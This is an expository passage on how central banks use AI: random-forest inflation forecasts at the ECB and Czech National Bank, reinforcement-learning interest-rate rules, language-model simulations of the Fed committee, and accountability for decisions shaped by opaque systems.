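A single tree forecasts poorly because it fits the noise in its data too closely, so forecasters grow many different trees and combine them. *Density forecasts of inflation* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2024), which introduced the ECB's model, uses 500. Each tree is fitted to its own random draw of past months, and only a random third of the variables are available at each split. Every leaf must contain at least ten data points.

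To get a range as well as an average, the computer counts how often each past period lands in the same leaf as today and turns the counts into weights. In Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*, the forecast takes this form:

probability that inflation is at most q = total weight of the past periods in which it was at most q

Suppose the forest gives weights of 0.35 each to quarters G and H, 0.2 to F and 0.1 to E. The average forecast is about 3.0 per cent. The probability of inflation at or below 2.5 per cent is 0.1 + 0.2, or 30 per cent. The ECB's charts show the range from the 16th to the 84th percentile, which here runs from 2.5 to 3.3 per cent. If the official projection were 2.4 per cent, it would lie below this range, and the staff would report an upside risk.

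The weights also show that this forest can't forecast inflation above 3.3 per cent, even if wages start growing by 10 per cent, because inflation was never higher in its data. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), a study of the British power market, calls this limit a liability for unprecedented events and an advantage when familiar ones recur. A linear model can extrapolate beyond its data, though the resulting forecast may be wrong.

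### How well the ECB's forest forecasts

Lenza and colleagues, whose paper later appeared in the *European Economic Review*, tested the forest on the years 2002 to 2022. Each forecast used only data from before its date. The table compares the forest's typical errors, in percentage points, with those of the official projections.

| Months ahead | Headline inflation: forest | Headline inflation: official | Core inflation: forest | Core inflation: official |
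|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Core inflation leaves out energy and food. The forest roughly matched the official projections up to six months ahead, apart from headline inflation at three months, and did worse at longer horizons. It had the advantage of revised data that nobody had at the time, but the official forecasters could allow for announced tax changes or the invasion of Ukraine.

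The forest was also about as accurate as an average of 500 small linear models, each a VAR with inflation and four randomly chosen variables. It was slightly better for core inflation and slightly worse for headline inflation a year ahead. The linear models did better during and after the 2008 crisis, and the forest did better in the years of low inflation before the pandemic. Both forecast the inflation surge at the end of the sample poorly. Lenza and colleagues recommend using the forest alongside existing models, and these results would not support a much stronger recommendation.

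They ran a similar forest on French data up to late 2023. It reacted more slowly than the French statistical office's forecasters when inflation jumped after the invasion, then missed the broad decline that began in May 2023. Hendry and Mizon's location shifts cause the same sequence of errors in linear models. A forest can represent a change in how inflation behaves only after training on some examples of it. Because every leaf must contain at least ten data points, the first few months of a new kind of inflation will be grouped with older, calmer months.

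When the forest's forecast was above that of the linear models, the ECB's official projection tended to be above theirs too, with a correlation of about 0.4 at three and six months. Since the ECB's other models were almost all linear, Lenza and colleagues infer that the staff's judgement was adding some of the same nonlinearity. The forest might therefore replace a little of that judgement with a calculation others can rerun, although a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the judgement unexplained.

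Arce and colleagues describe how the forest performed in 2025, when the ECB was using it. In the second and fourth quarters, its range for core inflation lay mostly or entirely above the official projection, and core inflation came in 0.2 percentage points above the projection both times. In the other two quarters, the projection was nearer the middle of the range and was more accurate.

That is a good record for the year, but it covers only four quarters. Someone choosing two of the four at random for high-inflation warnings would have chosen the right two one time in six. The forest also had more recent data for some of its forecasts. Staff ran it for the first quarter on 17 October, 29 November and 28 January, while the official projection used information from around the middle date. A miss of 0.2 points is also very small compared with the ECB's error for 2022. Two of the four people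 who wrote this assessment, Michele Lenza and Joan Paredes, had built the model.

### The Czech comparison

Since 2023, the Czech National Bank's economists and a machine-learning model have each estimated growth in the current quarter's GDP from the same data on the same day, before the official figure comes out. The data include weekly series such as electricity consumption and truck traffic. The economists could use all the bank's models and their own judgement, while the machine-learning model was a single forest of 1,000 decision trees that nobody adjusted. The economists' average error was 0.21 percentage points and the model's was 0.22, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), which summarises a speech published on 19 November.

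The main strength of this test is that the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known. An earlier study, *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* (Gawthorpe, 2021), found that a random forest beat the one-step-ahead forecasts of both the bank and the Czech finance ministry. But a researcher working with old data can try several versions of a model and see how each would have done. In the live test, the machine-learning model no longer had a lead.

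A tie is still impressive for a model that needs almost no labour. But the comparison covers at most 15 quarters, from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, and one more quarter could easily change the sign of a 0.01-point difference. The average also doesn't show whether the two sets of forecasts were wrong in the same quarters. If they weren't, averaging them would beat either alone, and the bank would have a reason to keep both. It would also help to know how well a forecast of the same growth rate every quarter would have done, since that method roughly matched the Fed's staff in the calm years before 2008.

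The comparison also excluded the pandemic, when the Bank of England's staff clearly outperformed its models. A random forest trained on ordinary quarters would have forecast poorly then too. The Czech test covers forecasts of the current quarter, but a rate decision has most of its effect one or two years later.

The bank's governor, Aleš Michl, said in the speech that the machine would soon be better than the economists, though for now "the judge remains human". He also co-authored the Czech inflation forest. The ECB's forest always takes the middle of the range as its single forecast, while the Czech one gives more weight to whichever parts of the range have been most accurate over the previous 12 months. If inflation keeps coming in high, the forecast moves towards the top of the range, much as a forecaster would raise an add-factor. Blaha and colleagues report that this improved accuracy,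 especially when inflation was high. They also cite studies in which simpler linear methods beat forests for Japanese core inflation and gave steadier forecasts of British inflation.

### How staff explain a forecast

A policymaker will want to know why the forecast has gone up, but nobody can tell by reading a model's 500 decision trees. Blaha and colleagues answer the complaint that such models are "black boxes" with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. Here, the method divides the difference between today's forecast and the average forecast among the model's variables.

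In the invented tree, the average forecast is 1.9 per cent and today's is 3.2, so there are 1.3 points to divide among the inputs. The computer calculates what the tree would forecast from only some of today's figures, averaging over past values of the rest.

| What the tree knows about today | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 |
| Wage growth only | 2.8 |
| Price expectations only | 2.1 |
| Both | 3.2 |

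Wage growth raises the forecast by 0.9 points if it is added first and by 1.1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.0. Price expectations add 0.2 points if added first and 0.4 if added second, so their Shapley value is 0.3. Together the two values equal the 1.3-point effect of adding both variables. With 60 variables there are more than a billion billion combinations, so the ECB's economists use a method that uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values faster.

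The public sees the results as coloured bar charts. *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2025) reproduces one such chart from a March 2025 speech by Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist. The chart divides recent inflation in services and in industrial goods into contributions from wage growth, producer prices, economic activity, inflation expectations and other factors.

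A variable can contribute heavily to a forecast without being the cause of inflation. When Lenza and colleagues decomposed the forecasts for 2019 to 2022, most of the predicted rise in inflation came from inflation expectations and producer prices. Commodity prices contributed almost nothing, even though gas prices rose several-fold in that period. People had probably noticed higher energy prices and raised their expectations, so the surveys of expectations already contained that information. If the ECB had left the surveys out of the model, commodity prices would probably have contributed much more.

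The 2024 paper disclaims any "causal account" of why the predictions move and identifies only the variables the signal comes from. Arce and colleagues write more loosely that wages and selling price expectations were "the key forces" behind revisions to the core inflation projections in 2025. That is a fair description of the forecast, but a committee member could easily take it to mean that wages were pushing up prices, and vote accordingly.

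### Why a good forecaster can't choose the rate

The three-month Euribor, an interest rate on loans between banks that closely follows the policy rate, contributed more than any other variable to the ECB forest's forecasts of both headline and core inflation. The higher the Euribor was, the higher the forecast. If this relationship were causal, the ECB could lower inflation by cutting rates.

Lenza and colleagues sensibly explain that rates are high when the central bank expects high inflation and is trying to restrain it. Suppose a central bank sets its rate at 5 per cent whenever it sees inflation heading for 5 per cent, and thereby holds inflation to 4. When inflation is heading for 2, it sets the rate at 2 and inflation is 2. A forest trained on this history will correctly predict 4 per cent inflation when the rate is 5. But if the bank raises its rate to 5 when inflation is heading for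 2, inflation will fall below 2 and the forest will still forecast 4.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the central bank had a reason for setting each of those rates. To measure the effect of a rate change, economists need changes that the bank did not make in response to the outlook, or a way to isolate the part of a change that was not such a response, as Burr and Willems did with market surprises. Even a model that solved this problem would face the Lucas critique if the bank changed its whole approach to setting rates.

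The same difficulty can affect the forest's ordinary forecasts once policymakers rely on them. If the ECB tightens whenever the forest signals an upside risk, and the tightening works, the new data will show signals followed by normal inflation. The next version of the forest will give those signals less weight, only because the bank acted on them. The ECB's use of the forest is probably too recent and too limited for this to matter much yet.

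*BISTRO* is a general-purpose forecasting model for economic time series from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. It can also forecast one series given an assumed path for another, so a user could presumably enter a higher interest rate. But unless the model separates policy from the conditions that prompted it, the output describes what has usually accompanied such a path. The ECB still compares policies using ECB-BASE and its DSGE models, whose equations specify how spending and prices respond to a rate, though those equations may be wrong.

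### Language models and the spread of AI

Central banks now use AI for much more than forecasting, though surveys suggest that much of the use is routine. When the Irving Fisher Committee (IFC), a group of central bank statisticians hosted by the BIS, surveyed its members in 2024, they were experimenting with generative AI to find information, write code and analyse data, but many central banks were still at an early stage. By March 2026, the IFC's *Data science in central banking* (2026) listed economic and monetary analysis, statistics production, financial supervision and payments oversight among the activities for which central banks were using or exploring AI.

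In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, up from about two in 2023 and 2024. But finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* reports that more than 60 per cent of central bank respondents to a survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, said AI did not yet support their core operations. Those who did use it mainly summarised data or scanned markets. The survey also asked which currencies central banks wanted to hold, so many of the respondents probably managed reserves and had little to do with forecasting.

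The Czech National Bank has gone further and asked language models for forecasts. *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* describes how staff asked OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2, both since superseded, directly about future inflation. The models could draw on recent statistics, reports and economic outlooks, so their answers offered a second opinion that took little effort to get. It is less clear how independent that opinion was, because a model that has read the published forecasts may largely repeat them.

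Language models are also unusually hard to test on past data. An economist can withhold the data for 2022 from a random forest, but a language model trained later was probably trained on text saying that inflation soared that year, and telling it to assume the date is 2021 does not remove that information. *BISTRO* reports that its model anticipated how persistent and widespread the 2021 surge would be. Later data is easier to withhold from a model of that kind, but its designers still knew which episode it would have to get right. A record of forecasts made in advance, like the Czech one for GDP, avoids both problems, but at four quarters a year it takes a long time to build, and the models change much faster.

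## AI systems that learn to set the interest rate, from 2021

A forecasting model trained on history is a poor guide to choosing the policy rate, because history rarely shows what a different rate would have done. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, avoids this problem by letting the program set any rate in a simulated economy and observe the result. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) were, as far as they knew, the first economists to train a program to act as a central bank this way, in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, a paper for Germany's Bundesbank.

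### Learning by trial

The researcher has to define a state, an action and a reward. The state is the information available at each decision, usually inflation, the output gap and the previous policy rate. The action is the new rate, or a change in it. The reward is the negative of the loss, so maximizing the reward minimizes the loss.

The simplest method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry, Q, for every action in every state. The entry estimates the total reward from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each simulated quarter the program corrects one entry:

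new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ discounts the future. Suppose that in the toy economy inflation is 4 per cent, the output gap is zero and the rate is 5 per cent. The program can hold the rate or move it by half a point, and its reward is the negative of the loss, (π − 2)² + x². Raising the rate makes the next gap −0.25 and leaves inflation at 4, so the reward is −4.06. Holding the rate gives a slightly better reward of −4.

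But suppose that after earlier practice the table's best entry is −30 for the state that follows a rise and −40 for the state that follows a hold. With γ at 0.99, the rise is worth −4.06 − 29.7 = −33.8, and the hold is worth −43.6. If the old entry for the rise was −40 and α is 0.1, the new one is −39.4. After many such corrections, the entry for the rise reflects the lower inflation that comes several periods later.

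The program also has to try some actions at random, or it would never discover that an unfamiliar one is better. No central bank could experiment like that on a real economy, so the program has to train in a simulator.

Optimal control has the same aim and uses the same kind of loss function. But it needs the model's equations in a form that a solver can handle, whereas a learning program only needs a simulator that can produce the next quarter. This makes it easier to include curved relationships and a floor under interest rates. The resulting policy can be curved too, if the researcher represents it by a neural network such as

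policy rate = a + Σ d × tanh(b × inflation + c × output gap + e)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve and each term in the sum has its own b, c, d and e. One of Hinterlang and Tänzer's networks has ten such terms, which makes 41 numbers in all. Taylor's rule has three. Anyone can print the 41 numbers, but none of them is "the response to inflation".

### Two economies from the same data

Hinterlang and Tänzer built two simulators from American data for mid-1987 to mid-2007. Each predicts inflation and the output gap from their recent values and the policy rate. One is linear, and the other consists of small neural networks and fits the data with an average squared error about 25 per cent lower. The program then learned a policy in each, with equal weights on inflation and the output gap. The table compares the simplest learned rules, which have the same form as Taylor's.

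| Inflation | Output gap | Taylor's rule | Learned in the linear economy | Learned in the network economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 7.0 | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | −2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

When inflation is on target and there is no output gap, the two learned rules set interest rates 2.6 percentage points apart, although both come from the same 80 quarters of data. Hinterlang and Tänzer call the learning method "model-free" and think this reduces model uncertainty. It is model-free only in that the program is never given the model's equations. The program still learns entirely from data those equations generate, so if they are wrong, the policy will be too.

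In a replay of 1987–2007 in the linear economy, the loss was 1.80 under the learned rule, 1.91 under the Fed's actual policy and 1.96 under Taylor's rule. The gains were much larger in the network economy, where linear rules reduced the loss by more than 35 per cent and nonlinear rules by more than 43 per cent.

But in the network economy a higher policy rate raises inflation whenever the output gap is negative. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this comes from the 1990s, when the economy recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers became cheaper. Taylor's rule does badly there because it raises the rate when inflation is high, which in a slump raises inflation further. So some of the learned rules' advantage probably comes from adapting to a flaw in the simulator. The ECB's forest had also linked higher interest rates to higher inflation, but nobody was using it to choose a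 rate.

One of the curved rules also lowers the policy rate when output is well above its sustainable level and inflation is above target. In the data, inflation never exceeded 4.2 per cent and the output gap never exceeded 2.4, so the program may have had no training in such conditions. American inflation rose far above 4.2 per cent in 2022. A committee member can work out in advance what rate Taylor's formula gives at 8 per cent inflation, but can find out what a network would do only if someone thinks to run that case.

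Dundua and Gorgodze, in a working paper for the National Bank of Georgia, also found that learned interest-rate rules were significantly nonlinear. Nonlinearity can be a feature of good policy, for instance because rates cannot fall far below zero, or an accident of training, and the rule's shape alone is not enough to tell which.

### An economy with a curve in it

*Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025) explains the curve by how people form inflation expectations. When inflation is at or below 2 per cent, people mostly expect it to return to target. Above 2 per cent, their expectations depend much more on recent inflation. Flak fitted the simulator to American data for 1969–2024. The loss function gives squared rate changes twice the weight of squared excess inflation, and the squared output gap four times the weight. With these weights, each term makes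 up about a third of the total loss under Taylor's rule.

Flak first tested the method in a simpler economy whose best policy is known. After ten million simulated quarters, the learned policy typically missed the inflation target by 2.48 points, compared with 2.47 for the best possible policy and 2.54 for a version of Taylor's rule.

In the full economy, the program received only inflation, the output gap and the previous policy rate. Taylor's rule also used the true value of r*, which no real central bank knows. The table gives the loss relative to Taylor's rule in three versions of the economy.

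| How people form expectations | Taylor's rule | Taylor's rule with a poor estimate of r* | Learned policy without r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Curve that fits the data best | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| Stronger curve | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.51 |

The learned policy beats the Taylor rule by 11 per cent without knowing r*, which is a good result. Its lead falls to about 6 per cent when the rule's coefficients are tuned to the simulator. Flak expects a tuned Taylor rule to win easily in the linear economy.

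The size of the gain therefore depends on the curve, and the evidence for the curve is weak. Compared with a straight line, the curve reduces the unexplained variation in survey expectations by only about 1 per cent. It is hard to tell from the data whether the learned policy would gain 11 per cent or nothing.

In all these comparisons the program also received the true output gap. The loss rose by about a fifth when Flak withheld r*, and doubled when Flak withheld the gap as well. An inaccurate estimate of the gap, like the one policymakers had in the 1970s, could do more harm than having no estimate, but Flak left the study of such measurement errors to later research.

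In early versions of the simulator, a bad shock could start a spiral of falling prices once the policy rate reached zero. The program learned to keep inflation above target as insurance against this. Flak called the policy unrealistic and changed the simulator so that expectations were firmer when inflation was low. Yet several economists have argued for a higher inflation target for the same reason, so the policy was arguably sensible. Jon Faust complained that the builders of DSGE models keep adjusting them until the answers look acceptable, and his complaint applies here too.

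Flak then gave the trained program real-time American data from 1965 to 2020. Its recommendations had a correlation of 0.87 with the Fed's actual rate, compared with 0.77 for Taylor's rule. But this held only when the output gap estimates had a similar average and spread to those in the simulator. With other published estimates, the program matched the Fed less closely than Taylor's rule did, which Flak takes as a sign of overfitting.

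A preliminary run in FRB/US may be more informative, because the Fed built that model for other purposes. The learned policy's loss was 5 per cent lower than the Taylor rule's under the loss function that the Fed's staff use. Inflation was steadier under the learned policy, but unemployment and interest rates were less steady.

### Nine methods compared

*Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) compared nine learning methods in a linear model fitted to American data for 1955–2025. With most of the methods, the program could raise or lower the policy rate by half a point, or hold it. Each test ran for up to 20 simulated years. The scores are total rewards, so a figure closer to zero is better.

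| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Q-learning | −615 | 310 |
| Deep Q-network | −681 | 438 |
| Taylor's rule | −683 | 502 |
| Never changing the rate | −715 | 409 |
| SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning | −786 | 447 |

Standard Q-learning, with a table of 1,512 states, performed best. The deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, did no better than Taylor's rule. A version of Q-learning with more possible actions and longer training did worse than the standard one.

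Even the top method's lead may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues ran each method 100 to 200 times. If the runs were independent, the 66-point difference between the top two methods has a standard error of roughly 40 to 55 points. Wang and colleagues call the size of the effect negligible.

Their model economy also gives reinforcement learning little chance to prove useful, because optimal control can compute the best policy directly, apart from the restriction to half-point steps. The comparison did not include that policy, so it does not show how far any of the nine fell short of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, because they trained and tested in the same fixed model, the scores measure how well each method optimises and give little indication of what would happen if the economy changed.

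### Changing the economy after training

The toy economy shows how much this can matter. Suppose the loss is again (π − 2)² + x², with no penalty for moving the rate. With enough practice, a perfect learner would arrive at the policy that optimal control gives:

i = r* + π + 1.77(π − 2) + 2.04x

It has the same form as Taylor's rule but reacts far more strongly. Suppose that after training, interest rates turn out to have twice the assumed effect on spending, so that the 0.5 in the first equation becomes 1. An error of that size would be a modest surprise, given how widely the British estimates vary. The table shows the total loss when inflation starts at 4 per cent and the output gap at zero.

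| | Economy used in training | Interest rates twice as powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 18.1 | never settles |
| Taylor's rule | 21.9 | 19.1 |

The learned policy is 17 per cent better in the economy it was trained on, but in the other economy its every correction overshoots. The output gap there goes to −3.5, then 0.8, −3.0 and 1.4, and the swings eventually grow if the policy rate can go slightly below zero. A penalty on rate changes, which Flak included, as did Wang and colleagues, would make the learned policy change the rate less sharply.

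Hinterlang and Tänzer also tested their linear rules outside the simulator, in 11 DSGE models where people adjust to the central bank's behaviour. Inflation and output were generally steadier than under the usual rules, and the learned rules that also responded to the previous quarter's figures did better than those that didn't. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a learned policy can work in an economy it was not trained on. But it covers only formulas with three to five coefficients, which a committee could read and criticise like any other. Hinterlang and Tänzer did not test the curved rules behind the 43 per cent gain, and Flak notes that doing so would require more demanding solutions of the DSGE models.

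Flak proposes two ways to make training safer. One is to draw new parameters for the simulator at the start of each run, so the program trains in many economies. Levin and Williams followed the same principle when they chose their compromise rule by its average loss across models. The other way is to train a second program to make the first one fail. This second program is much like the imaginary opponent in robust control. Either method could have prevented the failure in the toy economy, but only if the strength of policy had varied during training.

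Neither deals with the Lucas critique unless the simulated people also change their behaviour. Hinterlang and Tänzer expect the problem to be small, because they compare policies within a period when the Fed was already in effect targeting inflation. Their argument is close to Sims's old defence of policy models, and it is reasonable for a rule that resembles past policy but harder to accept for one that sets the rate at 11.3 per cent when inflation is 4 per cent.

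Flak hopes that reinforcement learning could eventually answer Kydland and Prescott's objection as well, since programs have learned to beat people at games in which players anticipate each other's moves. But those games have fixed rules, and a program can play millions of rounds against capable opponents. A central bank's program would have to practise against simulated households and investors, whose reactions an economist has to specify.

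### Households that learn

In the Bank of England staff paper *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) used a learning program to make the household's decisions in a small DSGE model, while the central bank followed a fixed rule. The program chooses how much the household consumes, saves and works. It is rewarded according to the household's well-being and starts with no knowledge of how the economy works.

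The model has two possible long-run outcomes, one with inflation at the target of 4 per cent a year and one with inflation of about 0.6 per cent. In the long run, the policy rate has to equal inflation plus the real return that savers require. The central bank's rule is steep near the target but flattens at low inflation because the rate has to stay above zero, so the rule meets this condition at both inflation rates.

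People in earlier models learned by averaging past data, and they learned to reach one of these outcomes under only two of the four policy mixes. In one mix, the central bank responded more than one for one to inflation and taxes rose enough to control the public debt. In the other, both policies did the opposite. Chen and colleagues found that their household could learn the outcome under all four mixes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) treats this extension as their paper's main claim. If real people learn in a similar way, a central bank can't dismiss a bad outcome on the ground that nobody would learn it.

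The result depends heavily on when learning stops. In the first experiment the household reached the rational solution after about 750,000 simulated quarters, then drifted away. In a longer run it moved around the solution in long cycles. Chen and colleagues got convergence in all four cases by freezing each choice at its correct value once it came within 0.01 per cent of that value. They could do this because, unlike a real household, they already knew the solution. They had also restricted the household's choices to a narrow range around that solution.

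When Chen and colleagues widened the range to include both outcomes, the household settled at the 4 per cent target under either tax policy, even though it would have been slightly better off with low inflation. That is mildly encouraging for central banks that respond strongly to inflation. But the household took between five and ten million quarters to get there, and each case rests on a single random starting point. They suggest that a population could learn faster because people learn from one another, but did not model this.

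None of these experiments trained the central bank and the public together. Flak sketches a first step, in which households re-estimate a forecasting equation every quarter. The central bank's program would then train on an economy that changes in response to its policy, and the drifting household suggests that such training might not converge.

### Committees made of language models

In a 2025 George Washington University working paper, Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair used language models to simulate the members of the Fed's rate-setting committee at its July 2025 meeting. They gave the models economic data from the time and information about each member's background and views. When they added political pressure to the scenario, the simulated committee became more divided.

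The language models learned from text, with no simulated economy and no loss function, so the exercise can't show whether a decision was good for inflation or jobs. At most it can show how a committee might argue and vote. Even that is hard to test on past meetings, because a model may have read the outcome during training. A model trained before the July 2025 meeting would avoid this problem, but that meeting's vote was easy to predict. Investors were almost certain that the Fed would hold its rate, and the two governors who dissented had already said publicly that they were open to a cut.

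The finding about political pressure is harder still to check. A language model prompted with a president's attacks on the Fed may reproduce what journalists and academics have written about such attacks, which could differ from what officials do in private. The real committee met while President Trump was publicly demanding lower rates, so there is no real version of the meeting without that pressure to compare with the simulation. The Fed releases its transcripts after about five years, so from early 2031 researchers should at least be able to compare the simulated arguments with the real ones.

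## Accountability for decisions made with opaque systems

Central banks say they will keep setting interest rates themselves. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) advised in June 2024 that AI should not replace people in that job, according to BusinessLIVE's *Central banks ‘must prepare for profound impact of AI’* (2024). OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), which draws on a working group of central bankers, reports that they have "no interest in outsourcing judgement to machines".

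Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada doubt, in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), that AI will remain just an adviser. They expect officials to trust a system that is usually right and gradually lose the ability to do without it, until "there may be no alternative to accepting its advice". Committees have so far found it easy to reject a model's advice, as the Riksbank's majority did for years. But they had economists who could produce a different forecast. A bank that had replaced those economists with the system would have no other forecast to compare with the system's.

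### The case for an opaque system

Nobody can inspect a committee member's reasoning either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had mattered. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that it is a double standard to demand more explanation from software than humans provide.

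Danielsson (2023), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Central Banker*, accepts that people make more mistakes than AI, but argues that we can question people about hypothetical cases before appointing them, make them justify their answers, and dismiss them if they fail. For example, Australia's central bank indicated in 2021 that its rate would probably not rise until 2024, then raised it in May 2022. In 2023, the government did not give the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, a second term. The threat of dismissal does not work on a program, which has no job to lose. The argument about hypothetical cases is weaker, because anyone with access to a program can test it on thousands of them.

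Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors made that point in 2018 about discrimination. An auditor can change one fact about a job applicant, run the program again and see whether the decision changes, which is impossible with a human recruiter. An economist could likewise change the inflation figure given to the system from 3 to 4 per cent and nothing else, or run the system through thousands of simulated histories, as researchers do with learned interest-rate policies. The results are only as good as the simulator, and they apply only to the version tested. In a Bank of Canada staff paper, *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (2026), Chapman, Desai and colleagues warn that past results are hard to replicate when an AI tool's training data keep changing.

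A program also has no stake in the next election. The economist Thomas Drechsel studied meetings between American presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and found that political pressure for lower rates raised prices without raising output. But people still choose the program's loss function and training data, and decide when to retrain it. If a politician persuaded the central bank to cut r* in Taylor's rule from 1 to 0, every rate it prescribes would be a point lower, and anyone could see why. If the bank retrained a neural network with a little more weight on economic output, all the numbers inside the network might change, and outsiders could not tell political interference from a routine update.

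### Who answers for the decision

The Federal Reserve Act requires the Fed to record its votes on monetary policy and the reasons for each decision, and to report both to Congress. A government that appoints a conservative central banker already delegates decisions to someone with different priorities, but the banker can explain those decisions to a parliament.

In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (October 2026), Mustacchi argued that an algorithm cannot defend a decision in public or take responsibility for an error. A committee that votes on the rate remains formally responsible, but if AI has shaped the forecasts, risks and scenarios its members considered, it may be hard to work out whose judgement produced the decision. Mustacchi therefore wants central banks to be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone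 overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it.

Such a record would also help central banks track ordinary judgement, which Bernanke found the Bank of England tracked poorly. It would show who relied on the system, but not why the system produced a particular number. A committee member could truthfully testify that three people had checked the output and still be unable to explain why the rate had gone up.

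Danielsson and Uthemann add that when an authority employs many supervisors, perhaps only one of them makes a given mistake, whereas a single AI system would repeat it in every case. Running several systems helps until they disagree. They also worry that a bank punished by an AI supervisor could not appeal properly if the system can't give reasons. That objection hardly applies to the policy rate, which in practice nobody can appeal. In 1929 an American court refused to review the Fed's credit policy, saying that review would be "an unthinkable burden" on a banking system. Public explanation therefore matters more for interest rates than for supervision.

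### Traders who learn the system

The VoxEU column *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* describes a hypothetical Bank of England Bot called BoB. Because BoB's objectives are fixed, banks that deal with it repeatedly can learn them and find ways around them. BoB could add some randomness to its responses, but supervision has to be transparent and fair, and the banks could eventually learn the pattern of the randomness too.

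The column concedes that this may matter less for monetary policy, where people accept some deliberate ambiguity. Central banks also usually want investors to be able to predict their decisions. The greater danger is that traders manipulate the data the system uses. Suppose the system raises the policy rate by 0.05 points whenever a bond-market measure of expected inflation rises by 0.1. A trader with a one-year, $20 billion bet on higher rates gains $2 million for each 0.01-point increase, or $10 million in total. If pushing up the measure costs $4 million, the trader makes a $6 million profit. A committee that noticed a strange jump in one market would probably ignore it.

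In 2013 the European Commission fined several banks whose traders had colluded over Euribor, the interest rate that later contributed most to the inflation forecasts of the ECB's forest model. The authorities have since reformed how Euribor is calculated, but if a system set the policy rate mechanically, manipulating its inputs would be much more profitable.

### Conditions outside the training data

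Danielsson and Uthemann warn that algorithms can give confident advice on questions for which they have little or no relevant data. In his 2023 column, Danielsson says AI may come to make routine recommendations based on a Taylor-type rule better than staff do, but he leaves financial crises and rapidly rising inflation to people. It is hard to tell at the time which of these situations a committee faces. In August 2021 the Bank of England did not foresee how far inflation would rise, so a committee using Danielsson's division might well have left the decision to AI.

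A central bank can easily program an alarm for inflation higher than any in the training data, but a change in how the economy works is harder to catch, because inflation and output may both look ordinary. Suppose that the central bank in the toy economy uses the learned policy from the previous section, and that the effect of interest rates has doubled. Inflation is 4 per cent and the output gap is zero, so the policy sets a rate of 8.54 per cent.

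| Period | Expected output gap | Actual output gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.77 | −3.54 | −1.77 |
| 2 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 1.84 |

If ordinary shocks to output have a standard deviation of one point, chance alone produces an error as large as the first about once in 13 periods. Two such errors in a row have a probability of about 1 in 200. Staff with a separate forecast of the policy's effects could therefore detect the problem fairly quickly without understanding the policy. They still wouldn't know what had changed, and the usual add-factor wouldn't help because the errors have opposite signs.

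### How long a track record would take

If nobody can inspect a system, a long record of good results might be a substitute. Suppose it really does reduce the variability of inflation by 10 per cent, and that each year's inflation is independent and normally distributed. With n years of data under each policy, the difference between the logarithms of the two measured standard deviations has a standard error of about 1/√n. A 10 per cent cut changes the logarithm by ln 0.9, or −0.105. For that to equal two standard errors,

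2/√n = 0.105, so n = (2/0.105)² ≈ 360

The country would need about 360 years under the system and another 360 under the committee.

| True cut in the variability of inflation | Years needed under each policy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 360 |
| 20% | 80 |
| 30% | 31 |
| 50% | 8 |

Even after 720 years, the measured difference would reach two standard errors only about half the time, because chance could make it smaller than the true difference. Raising the probability to four in five would take about 730 years under each policy. Inflation also carries over from year to year, so each year adds less new information. If half of any deviation persists into the next year, the 360 years per policy become 600.

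If thirty-six central banks shared the experiment, they would produce 360 years of data in a decade. But an energy shock like the one in 2022 hits most of them at once, so the years would be far from independent. The countries that adopted the system would probably also differ from those that did not.

A record can expose a very bad system sooner. About eight years of data under each policy would be enough to detect a system that doubled the variability of inflation, though by then the damage would be done. Rare disasters are harder to test for. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If the years are independent, there is a 79 per cent chance that a system's first decade will pass without a crisis.

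Forecasts are much easier to compare than interest-rate decisions, because two forecasters can predict the same quarter and face the same shocks. The Czech National Bank needed less than four years to find that its model forecast roughly as well as its economists. But a good forecasting record isn't enough to qualify a system to set interest rates.

### The standard for commercial banks' models

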